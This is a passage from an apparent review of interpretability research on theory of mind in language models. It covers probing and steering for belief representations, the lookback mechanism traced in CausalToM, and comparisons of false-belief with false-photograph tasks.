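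The observer's label is easy to predict because it depends only on whether the statement names the newer milk. Noor's label depends on both which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap, and either fact alone gives the right label only half the time. A linear probe can't compute this combination from two separately stored facts, so the model must already have combined them, at least partly, in the heads where the probe succeeds.

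### What Zhu and colleagues transferred

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models use this information by pushing the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes in a direction taken from the probes. Pushing towards "true for Noor" had almost no effect, but pushing towards "true for Noor and false for the observer" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%. Its accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 95% to 85%, partly because it gave more answers in the wrong format.

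These figures do not test transfer, because they come from the same type of question that the researchers used to find the direction. Their main results for other types of question do not test it either, because they found new directions for each type. In a separate experiment, they took the direction from questions about what Noor believes given what she saw and applied it to questions about what she will do, and to questions about what she believes given what she did. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after steering. The last column averages the two kinds of story.

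| Model and question | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, what she will do | 92 → 90 | 30 → 40 | 26 → 33 | 61 → 65 |
| Mistral, belief from what she did | 91 → 73 | 22 → 38 | 16 → 22 | 56.5 → 55.5 |
| DeepSeek, what she will do | 77 → 75 | 48 → 57 | 31 → 37 | 62.5 → 66 |
| DeepSeek, belief from what she did | 64 → 57 | 50 → 57 | 29 → 28 | 57 → 57 |

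The direction made both models slightly better at predicting actions. When they had to infer a belief from an action, it made them better on false-belief stories but worse by the same amount on true-belief ones. In that task, the direction mostly made the models more likely to treat a character as mistaken, whether or not she was.

Zhu and colleagues also applied Mistral's direction to ToMi, an older benchmark with a different style of story. In one example, Evelyn leaves a cellar and Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on false-belief questions and from 66.0% to 67.9% on all questions.

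### Larger models and a stronger steering vector

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained their probes on the residual stream instead of on single heads. Probes for the character's belief were more accurate in larger models and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. For Llama-2, tuning raised the best probe's accuracy by 20 points at 7 billion parameters but only 5 at 70 billion.

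These probes were sensitive to wording. Accuracy on the character's belief fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added a second, unrelated statement. It generally fell even when they specified that the statement described her belief "in the end", which should have made the task clearer. Probes for the observer's label stayed at about 95% or above. If a model kept a stable record of what Noor believes, ten random tokens should not make that record harder to read.

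For steering, Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method. They recorded a model's activations on each story followed by the right answer, subtracted those for the same story followed by the wrong answer, and averaged the differences. They computed this vector from questions about what a character believes given what she saw, then used it for all three types of question. It had a large effect on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2:

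| Question | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from what she saw | 84 → 97 | 56 → 94 | 47 → 91 |
| What she will do | 78 → 80 | 51 → 71 | 38 → 54 |
| Belief from what she did | 72 → 97 | 48 → 94 | 31 → 87 |

Accuracy also rose on true-belief stories, so this vector did not simply push the model towards treating characters as mistaken. With Zhu and colleagues' method, the same model got both answers right for only 59% of story pairs on the first type of question, up from 47%.

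The gain on the third type of question is less impressive than it looks, because the question and both possible answers are word for word the same as in the task that produced the vector. Only the evidence in the story is different. The vector helped much less on questions about actions, which have new answers.

Bortoletto and colleagues also chose the vector's layer and strength separately for each score. For the smallest Llama-2 model, the reported 66% on true-belief stories came from layer 11 and the 71% on false-belief stories from layer 31, so no single steered model achieved both. In the first row of the table above, however, one setting produced all three scores.

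Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, used a similar vector on Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Accuracy on 1,000 false-belief stories from BigToM rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two possible answers in random order, so random guessing would score 50%. The unsteered model usually answered with the real state of the world. Steering weakened this bias, but the model still did slightly worse than chance.

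The vector corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it also turned about 75 right answers wrong. Chulo and Joshi report no scores for true-belief stories. They also derived the vector from BigToM stories and do not say that they kept those stories out of the test, so the result may not even show transfer to new stories.

They also suggest that emotional understanding underlies the improvement, because probes for "emotion perception" and similar processes responded more strongly after steering. They trained these probes on short first-person accounts written by Gemma, so their conclusion depends on the probes also working on third-person stories about baristas and farmers.

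### Videos, levers and negotiations

Some researchers have studied models that process images as well as text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, made videos of two agents moving between coloured rooms. A yellow agent sees a white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open. Meanwhile, the white agent moves to the purple room. The model must say where the yellow agent thinks the white one is.

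With steering, the model LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered both versions of a story correctly 22.0% of the time, up from 0.8%, and Qwen2-VL did so 31.2% of the time, up from 23.6%. Independent guesses would get both right 25% of the time. The Qwen2-VL figures are also inconsistent. After steering, it reportedly scored 60.4% on true-belief stories and 97.4% on false-belief ones. With those scores, it should have got at least 57.8% of pairs right, not 31.2%, even if its errors never fell on the same pair. The scores must come from different settings or stories, or contain an error.

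Li, Liu and colleagues trained new probes for each task, including one with videos of people searching their homes, but steered the models only on the researchers' own videos. Their probing method therefore worked on a second dataset, but they did not test whether any single direction worked on both.

*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) reports an experiment designed to test transfer from beliefs to actions. In it, two agents hold levers that keep gates open while a third passes through. The researchers asked four vision-language models whether one lever-holder saw the crossing, whether it knew the crossing had happened, and whether it should now let go. They found a direction for each question and measured its effect on the answers to all three.

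Probes could read the lever-holder's "belief" (whether it had seen the event) with 78% to 94% accuracy. In Gemma-4-E4B, steering along the belief direction had an effect of 33.3% on answers about belief, 29.9% on those about knowledge and 4.9% on those about action. The figures for Qwen2-VL were 15.3%, 29.2% and 0.0%. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent what their partner believes but don't use it to choose an action.

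That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. In both models, steering along the direction for the action question didn't change the answers to that question either. All four models answered "don't release" whatever had happened, so they weren't predicting action in a way that a belief could influence. The result fits the finding of Saxena and colleagues that a model can recognise a mental state without using it to predict behaviour. But it can't show whether a model that predicts actions well uses the same representation of belief to do so.

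In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) moved from having models answer questions to having them take part in conversations. They trained small adapters in the early layers of two models instead of adding a fixed vector. During training, they passed the resulting activations to a frozen copy of the model, which had to answer questions about negotiators' beliefs, desires and intentions. After training, the copy used the activations to write the next reply. Human judges rated the reasoning about other minds in Llama-3-8B's replies at 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.165 before training.

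This is a large change of task, but the training covered beliefs, desires and intentions together and involved no false-belief stories. The model may simply have learned to pay attention to what the other party wants. Li, Shi and Deng also found that the copy answered best with activations from the first few layers, and inferred that the model encodes mental states there. A simpler explanation is that early activations still contain most of the conversation's words, so the copy can work out the answer itself.

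### A scale of transfer

These experiments differ in how much changes between finding a direction and testing it. The table orders these changes roughly by how strictly they test a belief variable.

| What changes | Example | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and details | from Noor's milk to Ravi's mangoes | Zhu and colleagues; Bortoletto and colleagues | probes and vectors work, with varying accuracy |
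| Story template | from BigToM to ToMi | Zhu and colleagues | false-belief accuracy rises by 7 points |
| Type of question | from what Anna thinks to where she will look | Zhu and colleagues; Bortoletto and colleagues; Majumdar and colleagues | modest gains in text models, almost none in vision-language models |
| Content of the belief | from where the keys are to who the visitor is | Zhu and colleagues, in part | some transfer from an object's state to its location |
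| Source of the belief | from watching Ben to getting a call from him | none of these studies | unknown |
| Attitude | from what Anna believes to what she wants | Majumdar and colleagues, from belief to knowledge only | transfer between two closely related questions |

The transfer to ToMi is evidence of generalization to new content as well as a new template. BigToM questions are mostly about the state of something, such as whether a kiln is hot, while ToMi questions are about places. None of these studies tested a direction on beliefs about identity, which a registration tracker should be unable to represent.

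Inferring Noor's belief from what she did may look like a new source of belief. But it changes only how the model learns of her belief, and she still formed it by seeing the swap or missing it. A real test would find a direction with stories about seeing and apply it to stories in which someone is told something, is lied to or works it out. (The step from beliefs that a text states outright to beliefs a reader must infer bears more on whether the machinery is specific to belief.)

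The transfer from belief to knowledge is also a small step, since both answers depended on whether the lever-holder saw the crossing. None of these studies tested whether a belief direction leaves a character's desires unchanged, or whether it combines with them correctly.

### What else the directions could represent

A direction can carry over to a new task without representing belief if the old and new tasks share some other feature. That feature could be how well a statement fits the text before it. After "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk", a statement about oat milk may fit better than one about almond milk. A model trained to predict text has to compute this kind of fit for every subject.

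The same doubt applies to Bortoletto and colleagues' vector. They computed it by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it may represent correctness in general. Probes for truth have had a similar problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found such probes failed on negated statements, which suggests the probes had detected something that only correlated with truth.

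Another possibility is that these directions detect an event that someone missed. The most effective direction in Zhu and colleagues' study pointed towards "true for Noor and false for the observer", a combination that occurs only in false-belief stories. This would explain why it lowered accuracy on true-belief stories, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues' vector also did. Zhu and colleagues found that the direction responds most to the words describing Noor's desire and first action, the swap, and whether she saw it. A detector of missed events would respond to most of the same words.

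The video study has a similar problem. For false-belief stories, Li, Liu and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish videos that showed only what the yellow agent could see from videos that showed everything. The probes could have succeeded by detecting that part of the picture was missing.

Researchers could test this explanation with a story in which Anna sees Ben move her keys from the drawer to the bag but doesn't see him move her phone. If the vector represents missed events in general, it should push the model towards "drawer" when asked where Anna thinks her keys are. If it represents her beliefs, the answer should stay "bag".

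**A general push towards careful answering** could also explain some of the gains. Bortoletto and colleagues included control stories that replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, so answering doesn't require tracking who saw what. The vector improved scores on these stories too, raising the 13-billion-parameter chat model from 84% to 97%. They take this as evidence that the vector doesn't harm other abilities, but a general improvement in answering would produce the same result. The control scores exactly match the true-belief scores for all 12 models, both before and after steering, so the two sets of scores may not be independent.

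The baseline scores of some of the smaller models are also hard to interpret. The smallest Llama-2 model scored 44% on true-belief stories, 44% on false-belief stories and 44% on both together. A model that always chose the same letter could produce this pattern, and almost any change that stopped it from doing so might raise its score. The direction used by Zhu and colleagues seems to have a less general effect, because it left Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost unchanged at 57.7%.

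The usual controls don't rule out these explanations. Bortoletto et al. and Majumdar et al. both shuffled the labels and found that their probes' accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the probes had not memorised arbitrary labels. But a probe that detected missed events would also fall to chance, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the story.

Transfer may also depend more on the new task than on the vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found this for Gemma-3 12B, in experiments on whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. One vector worked on other datasets even though it pointed in a different direction from the vectors trained on those datasets. Studies of belief should therefore also test vectors from unrelated tasks. If a vector for cautious or polite answers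 improves false-belief accuracy as much as a belief vector does, the transfer is weak evidence about how the model represents belief.

### A behavioural test of the same idea

Researchers can also test for transfer without access to a model's activations by checking whether its answers in one setting predict its answers in another. Muchovej and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using their stories about fruit in containers and films at a festival. They argue that a theory of mind must be coherent, abstract and consistent.

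The coherence test covered every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents in the fruit stories. It compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a set of rule-based models. The full model combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, and the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the full model. However, the full model predicts that the character will choose the nearby box 85% of the time, so most cases do little to test whether GPT-4o took beliefs into account.

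In the film stories, GPT-4o matched the full model less closely, and the next-best match was a model that ignored beliefs. GPT-4o's results matched better between the two settings on beliefs than on actions. The steering results for Llama-2 show a similar pattern, in that the vector transferred better from one belief question to another than from beliefs to actions. The models and methods are too different for this similarity to be more than suggestive.

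To test whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent, Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out which mental states its predictions implied. These did not closely match the mental states it inferred when asked directly.

These failures may not extend to current models, since this version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024. The same is true of the results from the internal studies, which used Mistral-7B and Llama-2, both from 2023. A direction that transfers poorly in those models may transfer well in a newer one with a more general representation of belief.

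### What success and failure mean for each theory

All three theories predict transfer to new names, new templates and questions about actions. They only begin to disagree further up the scale.

If a direction found with stories about places also worked for beliefs about identity, that would favour theory-theory over a minimal account. If it failed, that would count against theory-theory more than against simulation theory. A model that simulates Anna might use one process to track her keys and another to recognise a visitor, so the results could be in different parts of its activations. Whatever keeps the model's own knowledge out of the simulation should still carry over.

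If a probe or steering vector carried over from tasks where a character sees something to tasks where the character is told about it, that would help rule out the possibility that it only detects missed events. It would not settle the dispute with minimal accounts of mindreading, because Butterfill allows registrations to have more than one source.

Attitudes need a different kind of test, because a belief direction should not change the desires the model attributes to Anna. Suppose a vector makes the model more likely to answer that she still thinks the keys are in the drawer. In the story about the pens, she wants to avoid the keys. If the model uses a theory or a simulation, the same vector should make it more likely to predict that she will go to the bag. If it only tracks registrations, the vector should make the drawer the more likely prediction.

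Failed transfer is informative only if the model does well on the new task without steering and some other intervention can change its answers there. Researchers also need to try other layers and steering strengths, because the model may hold the same information in a different place when it answers a different question. The lever experiment did not meet the first two conditions for actions.

Even a steering vector that works on new tasks is the same in every story, so it can't contain what Anna believes in any particular one. At most, it can make the model rely more on information about her that the model has already computed. All three theories allow for this, whether the vector selects a belief, protects a simulation from the model's own knowledge or picks out a registration. To find out what it selects, researchers have to copy activations that differ from story to story and trace where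 the model uses them.

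## Following the computation step by step: the lookback experiments

Prakash and colleagues traced the computation for a complete belief question, from the names in the story to the model's answer. They wrote a causal model of the steps in between, predicted how each swap would change the answer, and tested those predictions on three language models.

### Stories in which nobody is mistaken

In a typical story from the CausalToM dataset, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Under its instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". Some stories add sentences about who can see whom.

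| What does the character believe? | Neither sees the other | Only Bob sees the other |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, about the bottle | beer | beer |
| Bob, about the cup | unknown | coffee |
| Carla, about the bottle | unknown | unknown |
| Carla, about the cup | coffee | coffee |

Prakash and colleagues wrote new stories, called CausalToM, because existing ones often stop making sense when one detail changes. In a BigToM story about a flood, someone opens a gate to release the water, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. In CausalToM, researchers can change any name, container or drink separately.

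The stories are so simple that they don't test false belief. Nobody refills a container, so characters can be ignorant of its contents but never mistaken about them. A model could answer every question by looking up what the container really holds and checking whether the character knows about it, without ever representing a belief that differs from the truth.

Three of the 15 models tested scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about seeing: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B, the model studied most closely, scored 95% without these sentences and 92% with them. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without them and 31% with them. Each swapping experiment used 80 samples that the model answered correctly, so the results only describe how these models reach correct answers.

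### Ordering IDs and two lookbacks

Suppose Llama-3-70B is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. As it processes the story, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The IDs depend on the order of mention, so Carla would be first in a story that mentioned her before Bob.

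The model then binds the IDs together. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of the second character and the second container next to the coffee's ID. When it reaches the question, it copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the final position, the colon after "Answer".

It still has to get from these IDs to a word, which takes two lookbacks. In a lookback, a later position holds a pointer and an earlier position holds a matching address. An attention head uses the match to fetch what the earlier position stores beside the address, called the payload. The head weights each earlier position s in proportion to

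exp(q · k(s) / √d),

where q is a vector of length d that the head computes from the later position, and k(s) is one that it computes from position s. If the pointer in q matches the address in k(s), their product is large and the head takes most of its information from there.

In the **binding lookback**, the pointer consists of the IDs for Carla and the cup. It matches the address stored at "coffee", and the payload is the ID "second drink". In the **answer lookback**, that ID becomes the pointer. It also leads to "coffee", but the payload is now the word itself. The table shows where Prakash and colleagues found each piece of information in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

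| Layers | Position | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | names and containers in the story | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | drinks in the story | IDs of the character and container, plus the drink's own |
| by 34 | end of the prompt | IDs of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | end of the prompt | ID of the drink that answers the question |
| after 56 | end of the prompt | the drink itself |

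Prakash and colleagues suggest that using IDs suits a model that processes text from left to right, because it can label the text before the question appears and retrieve the relevant information afterward.

### A swap that produces the wrong drink

The most convincing evidence comes from the answer that fits neither story.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
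|---|---|---|---|
| Base story | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | coffee |
| Source story | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | tea |

The researchers copied the vector at the final position from the source story into the base story, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector held the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the first drink in the base story, just as the correct answer in the source story is the first drink there.

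If the vector had held the words "Carla" and "cup" instead, the model would still have answered "coffee", because Carla fills the cup in both stories. Only an ID for the first drink leads to "beer". Prakash and colleagues also copied the whole vector, so the result doesn't depend on a search that might have made the wrong algorithm fit. In Llama-3-70B, they got the same result with a much smaller set of directions. They did not run this narrower test on the other two models, but the whole-vector swaps indicated the same mechanism there.

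To test the binding lookback, the researchers made a second version of the text with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They copied the activations at "beer" from one version to "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". This swapped the IDs stored with the two words without moving the words themselves. Between layers 33 and 38, the swap made the model answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup, because the IDs for Carla and the cup now led to the wrong drink.

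Another experiment changed the IDs at the characters' names and the containers. This change alone rarely affected the answer. The model copies these IDs to both the drinks and the question, so the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model answered "beer". Both results are hard to explain without something like a pointer and an address.

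### What changes when Bob can see Carla

The **visibility lookback** explains how the model can attribute a belief to someone who only watched. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues give an example in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*. In the base story, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can see the other. When asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model answers "unknown". In the source story, Carla can observe Bob, and the drinks are tea and water.

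When the researchers copied in the source story's activations for the sentences about seeing, between layers 10 and 23, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". The source story does not mention coffee, so the copied activations must have contained something more abstract, such as the fact that one character can see the other.

After layer 31, copying the activations at the question and answer positions had the same effect. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but making both together did. Prakash and colleagues infer that the sentences about seeing hold an address and the question holds a pointer, and that replacing only one of them breaks the match. This is plausible, but the same results would appear if the model moved the information over several layers and neither place held all of it in those layers. The evidence for this lookback is weaker than the evidence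 for the other two, since no swap produced an answer that only a pointer could explain.

What the visibility lookback fetches is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it fetches the ordering ID of the character being watched, which the model then uses to find that character's drink. To test this, they stopped the second sentence about seeing from drawing on earlier sentences, including the one about the watched character's action. The swap then worked less often, so the model needs some of that information.

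With only two characters, several payloads would lead to the same answer. The payload might give Bob access to what Carla did, to everything in the story, or just to any answer other than "unknown". Adding a third character, Dan, would distinguish some of these possibilities. If Bob can see Carla but not Dan, a payload that identifies Carla should leave Bob ignorant of what Dan put in his glass, while one that gives access to everything should not. But none of the three models consistently solved stories with three characters and sentences about seeing, so the researchers could not run this experiment.

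Behavioural evidence from other models makes it less likely that the mechanism is only a switch that turns "unknown" off. In stories by Steele and colleagues, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about what colour she thinks the cup is in 99% of cases. A switch that only turned "unknown" off could not choose between blue and red. However, this experiment changed the text, so it does not show where in the model the choice happens.

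### How far the mechanism generalises

Prakash and colleagues ran some of their swaps in Llama-3-70B on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. In one base story, the correct answer was "almond milk", the second of two kinds of milk. In the source story, on a different subject, it was "thrilling plot", the first of two options. Copying the final position from the source story into the base story between layers 33 and 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first kind of milk. Copying it after layer 59 made the model answer "thrilling plot".

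Swapping the information about whether a character saw the change also made the model give the other, wrong answer. The swap worked up to layer 17 when made at the sentence about seeing, and after layer 26 when made at the question. This pattern is much like the one in CausalToM, but Prakash and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories did not allow them to repeat every experiment.

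BigToM stories normally mention the state before the change first. An apparent pointer to the first state mentioned could therefore be a pointer to the old state. Testing the model on stories that mention the new state first would distinguish the two.

The directions that held the pointer at the final position also differed considerably between the two datasets. This is some evidence against theory-theory, which predicts that the same belief variable is used for beliefs with different contents. But different directions can overlap enough to have the same function, so researchers should test whether swapping activations along the CausalToM directions also changes answers in BigToM.

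Ordering IDs are probably not enough in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on sentences such as "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie". With 20 such pairs, position largely determined the answer for pairs at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The models also used the words themselves to find the right pair, and followed a direct pointer to the answer. Prakash and colleagues found their two basic lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B in stories with three characters, but a novel might require a different mixture of mechanisms.

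### How lookbacks compare with registration

The record stored at "coffee" looks like a registration because it links an agent, an object and a state. Butterfill and Apperly allow registrations to include properties other than location, so one could include the contents of a cup.

The records form differently. An agent registers an object by encountering it, even if she does nothing to it. In CausalToM, the model links Carla, the cup and the coffee because Carla poured the coffee, and this link exists before the model reaches the question. If Bob watches her, the model seems not to store a second record for him, but to work out only at the question that he has access to what Carla did.

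Researchers could check this by changing the character ID stored at "coffee" from Carla's to that of a third person whom Bob can't see. If Bob's knowledge depends on Carla's record, the model should now answer "unknown" for both Bob and Carla. If Bob has his own registration, the model should still answer "coffee" for him.

The wording of the stories may also cause the delay. The sentences about seeing come after the sentences about the drinks, and a transformer can't go back and add Bob to what it has already stored at "coffee". If the story first established that Bob could see Carla, the model might store his knowledge as soon as she poured the coffee.

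A delay would not rule out a minimal account either, because Butterfill and Apperly describe what a minimal mindreader has to compute but leave open how. A model that computed where Anna last encountered her keys only after reading the question would make the same predictions, and the same mistakes about identity, as one that updated a registration throughout the story. CausalToM can't show whether a model identifies the last encounter, because no character encounters the same object in two different states.

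### A theory of belief, or a shared lookup?

Theory-theorists can point to the visibility lookback. The model has a state that represents whether one character can see another, and changing this state changes the belief the model attributes. This is the part of belief's causal role that connects perception with what someone thinks. Beliefs formed by acting and by watching also lead to the same kind of pointer at the final position.

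But that pointer is a poor candidate for a belief variable, because it identifies the drink the model is about to name, and a question about the cup's real contents might produce the same pointer. The instructions also include the principle that people know what they have done or observed, so CausalToM does not show that the model would have come up with it on its own.

On the best simulation reading, the model has an ordinary way of looking up what is in a container. To answer a question about Bob, it selects the events he knows about and applies the same lookup to them. Several studies suggest that lookbacks are ordinary. Prakash and colleagues note that their earlier work on tracking objects, which involved no beliefs, found a step similar to the answer lookback.

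In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, removes them or moves them. For an object added to a box later, CodeLlama-13B uses a mechanism much like the one it uses for the box's original contents. The two mechanisms share few attention heads in their early stages but pass on positions through equivalent directions.

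Tang and colleagues also found that the model does not keep a running record of every box. Probes on the activations at the last word detected whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box held each object stayed below 30%, with chance at about 12%. The model mostly gathers the relevant information after the question identifies a box, so this delay is not specific to questions about beliefs.

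*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also suggests that models use some of the same machinery to track beliefs and objects. When researchers disabled units they had selected with belief tasks, the effect across 13 models was usually largest on object-tracking tasks. But shared machinery is weak evidence for simulation, because a model using a theory of belief would also need to look up information in the story.

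A better test would alter the ordinary lookup in a specific way. Tang and colleagues found that when someone removes an object from a box, the model suppresses that object as an answer for every box, not just that one. So it might leave the object out even after someone has put it in another box. If Anna watches this happen, a simulator should make the same mistake about what she thinks the second box contains. Cancelling the suppression partly corrected the model's own answers, so it should also correct a simulator's answers about Anna. A model that used a theory of belief would also pass this test if the theory relied on the same lookup, but not if it was a separate set of principles about other people's beliefs.

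### The experiments still missing

The lookback experiments do not cover most of the cases where the theories disagree. Their questions are only about what characters believe, not what they will do. Steele and colleagues did not test predictions of action either.

For an action question, researchers should change whether Anna saw the keys being moved, by swapping the activations of the sentence about seeing. If they instead copied the pointer to the answer at the final position, they could make the model name another place without changing what it attributed to Anna. Changing whether she saw the move should change the answers about both her belief and her action. Researchers could repeat this swap in the story about the pens, where Anna wants to avoid her keys, to test whether the model combines what she believes with what she wants.

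Testing how the model handles testimony would require separate stories. In some of Steele and colleagues' stories, the narrator states that Anna believes a cup is blue, but this differs from someone telling Anna that it is. Suppose Carla fills the cup with coffee and tells Bob that it contains tea. When asked what Bob believes is in the cup, the model will answer "coffee" if it treats being told like seeing and gives Bob access to Carla's record, but "tea" if it represents what Bob now believes. Researchers could also add a second story, in which Carla tells Bob the truth, to test whether being told and watching are interchangeable in swaps.

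Ordering IDs are especially well suited to studying the identity case. In the gift story, Anna saw the gift on the shelf and later saw the same box on the hall table, but took it for a parcel. The model could use separate object IDs for "the gift" and "the parcel" or a shared one. Researchers could test which it uses by replacing the ID of "the gift" in the question with that of "the parcel".

| How the model assigns IDs | Anna doesn't know they are the same | Anna knows |
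|---|---|---|
| Always separate | shelf → hall table | shelf → hall table |
| Always shared | hall table → hall table | hall table → hall table |
| Depends on what Anna knows | shelf → hall table | hall table → hall table |

Separate IDs in both versions would mean the model relies on the words used for the box, and a shared ID in both would fit registration. A model that attributes beliefs, whether through a theory or a simulation, should keep the IDs separate only while Anna is ignorant.

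## Is the machinery specific to belief?

The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced could be general retrieval steps, which would work just as well in a story without minds. Psychologists have faced a similar question about children who expect Maxi to look where his chocolate really is. These children may not understand beliefs, or they may struggle with anything that shows the world as it used to be. To separate these possibilities, researchers need a task that has the same structure as a false-belief task but involves no believer.

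### Outdated photographs

Deborah Zaitchik published such a task in 1990, using an instant camera. In a version with the keys, Ben photographs them in the drawer, puts the picture face down to develop, and then moves the keys to the bag. If someone asks where the keys are in the picture, the correct answer is "drawer", just as it is when Anna misses the move and someone asks where she thinks the keys are.

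According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, typically developing children find the false-photograph task about as hard as the false-belief task. Their difficulty may therefore come from the conflict between an earlier state of the world and the present one, rather than from belief itself.

In 1992 Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported that most of the autistic children they tested passed the photograph task but failed the false-belief task. They took this as evidence for a mechanism specialised for mental states. The review *Social cognitive impairment and autism* contrasts this view with more general accounts, in which children come to understand false beliefs as their memory, self-control and ability to consider alternative versions of the world improve. These improvements should help with photographs as well as beliefs, so general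 accounts don't easily explain why most of the autistic children passed only the photograph task.

Critics have questioned what the pattern shows. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign also pass the photograph task but struggle with false beliefs, which suggests that early access to language matters. The autistic and deaf children in these studies were also at least two years older than the comparison children, which may have helped them with photographs. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* points out that children with Down syndrome, Williams syndrome or specific language impairment fail false-belief tasks too. Failure is therefore a poor sign of damage to one particular mechanism, though this doesn't show that the ability these children lack is a general one.

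Josef Perner raised a more basic objection, that an outdated photograph isn't false. It correctly shows the drawer as it was when Ben took the picture, whereas Anna's belief is about where the keys are now. A signpost turned the wrong way is a closer match, because it misrepresents the present. In 2008 Susan Leekam, Perner and colleagues reported that preschoolers' performance on false-sign tasks was closely related to their performance on false-belief tasks. This favours the view that children use a general concept of representation rather than a mechanism specific to minds.

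Neuroscientists use the same comparison to find brain regions involved in mindreading. In *Taking common ground into account*, false-belief stories produced more activity than false-photograph stories in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain. Subtracting one condition from the other removes any activity they share, so the comparison can't show how much of the processing happens in the specialised regions.

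### Beliefs and photographs in one model

Sahin (2026) made this comparison inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. The prompts separately varied what an agent believed, the state of the world and the correct answer. Sahin used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect on the answer passes through a particular component, and representational similarity analysis, which shows which prompts produce similar activations. If an attention head's activations group stories by whether the belief matches the world, and not by whether the answer is "drawer" or "bag", the head probably carries information about the mismatch.

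Sahin found a group of heads like this in the middle layers. They affected the answer whether the outdated representation was a belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation doesn't match reality.

The result makes it less likely that the model relies only on memorised false-belief stories or on heads reserved for reasoning about minds. But it comes from one model, and Perner's objection to the photograph task applies here too. The heads might respond to any change between an earlier description and the present, even when no belief or picture represents the earlier state. Asking "where were the keys this morning?" would test this, because the answer depends only on the past.

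A mismatch detector also wouldn't be a belief variable, because its signal would be the same whether Anna wrongly thought the keys were in the drawer or in the car. Another part of the model would have to represent where she thought they were.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

In the first of two papers from July 2026, Steele and colleagues looked for the part of the model that supplies a belief's content. They compared beliefs that the text states, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", with beliefs that the model has to infer, as when Anna sees someone paint the cup blue but doesn't see someone else repaint it red.

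Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find eight directions that controlled the model's answer for each kind of belief, stated and inferred. They then tested each set of directions on the other kind of belief. A transfer score of 1 means the directions controlled the other kind as fully as the kind they were found for, and 0 means they did no better than random directions. In base models, which have had no further training as chatbots, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. The researchers call the shared directions a value slot.

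The two sets of directions overlapped only in part, with about three of the eight moderately aligned. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for stated beliefs controlled inferred beliefs less well, scoring 0.47, although the directions for inferred beliefs scored 0.89 on stated ones. So the representations of the two kinds of belief share a core but may not be identical.

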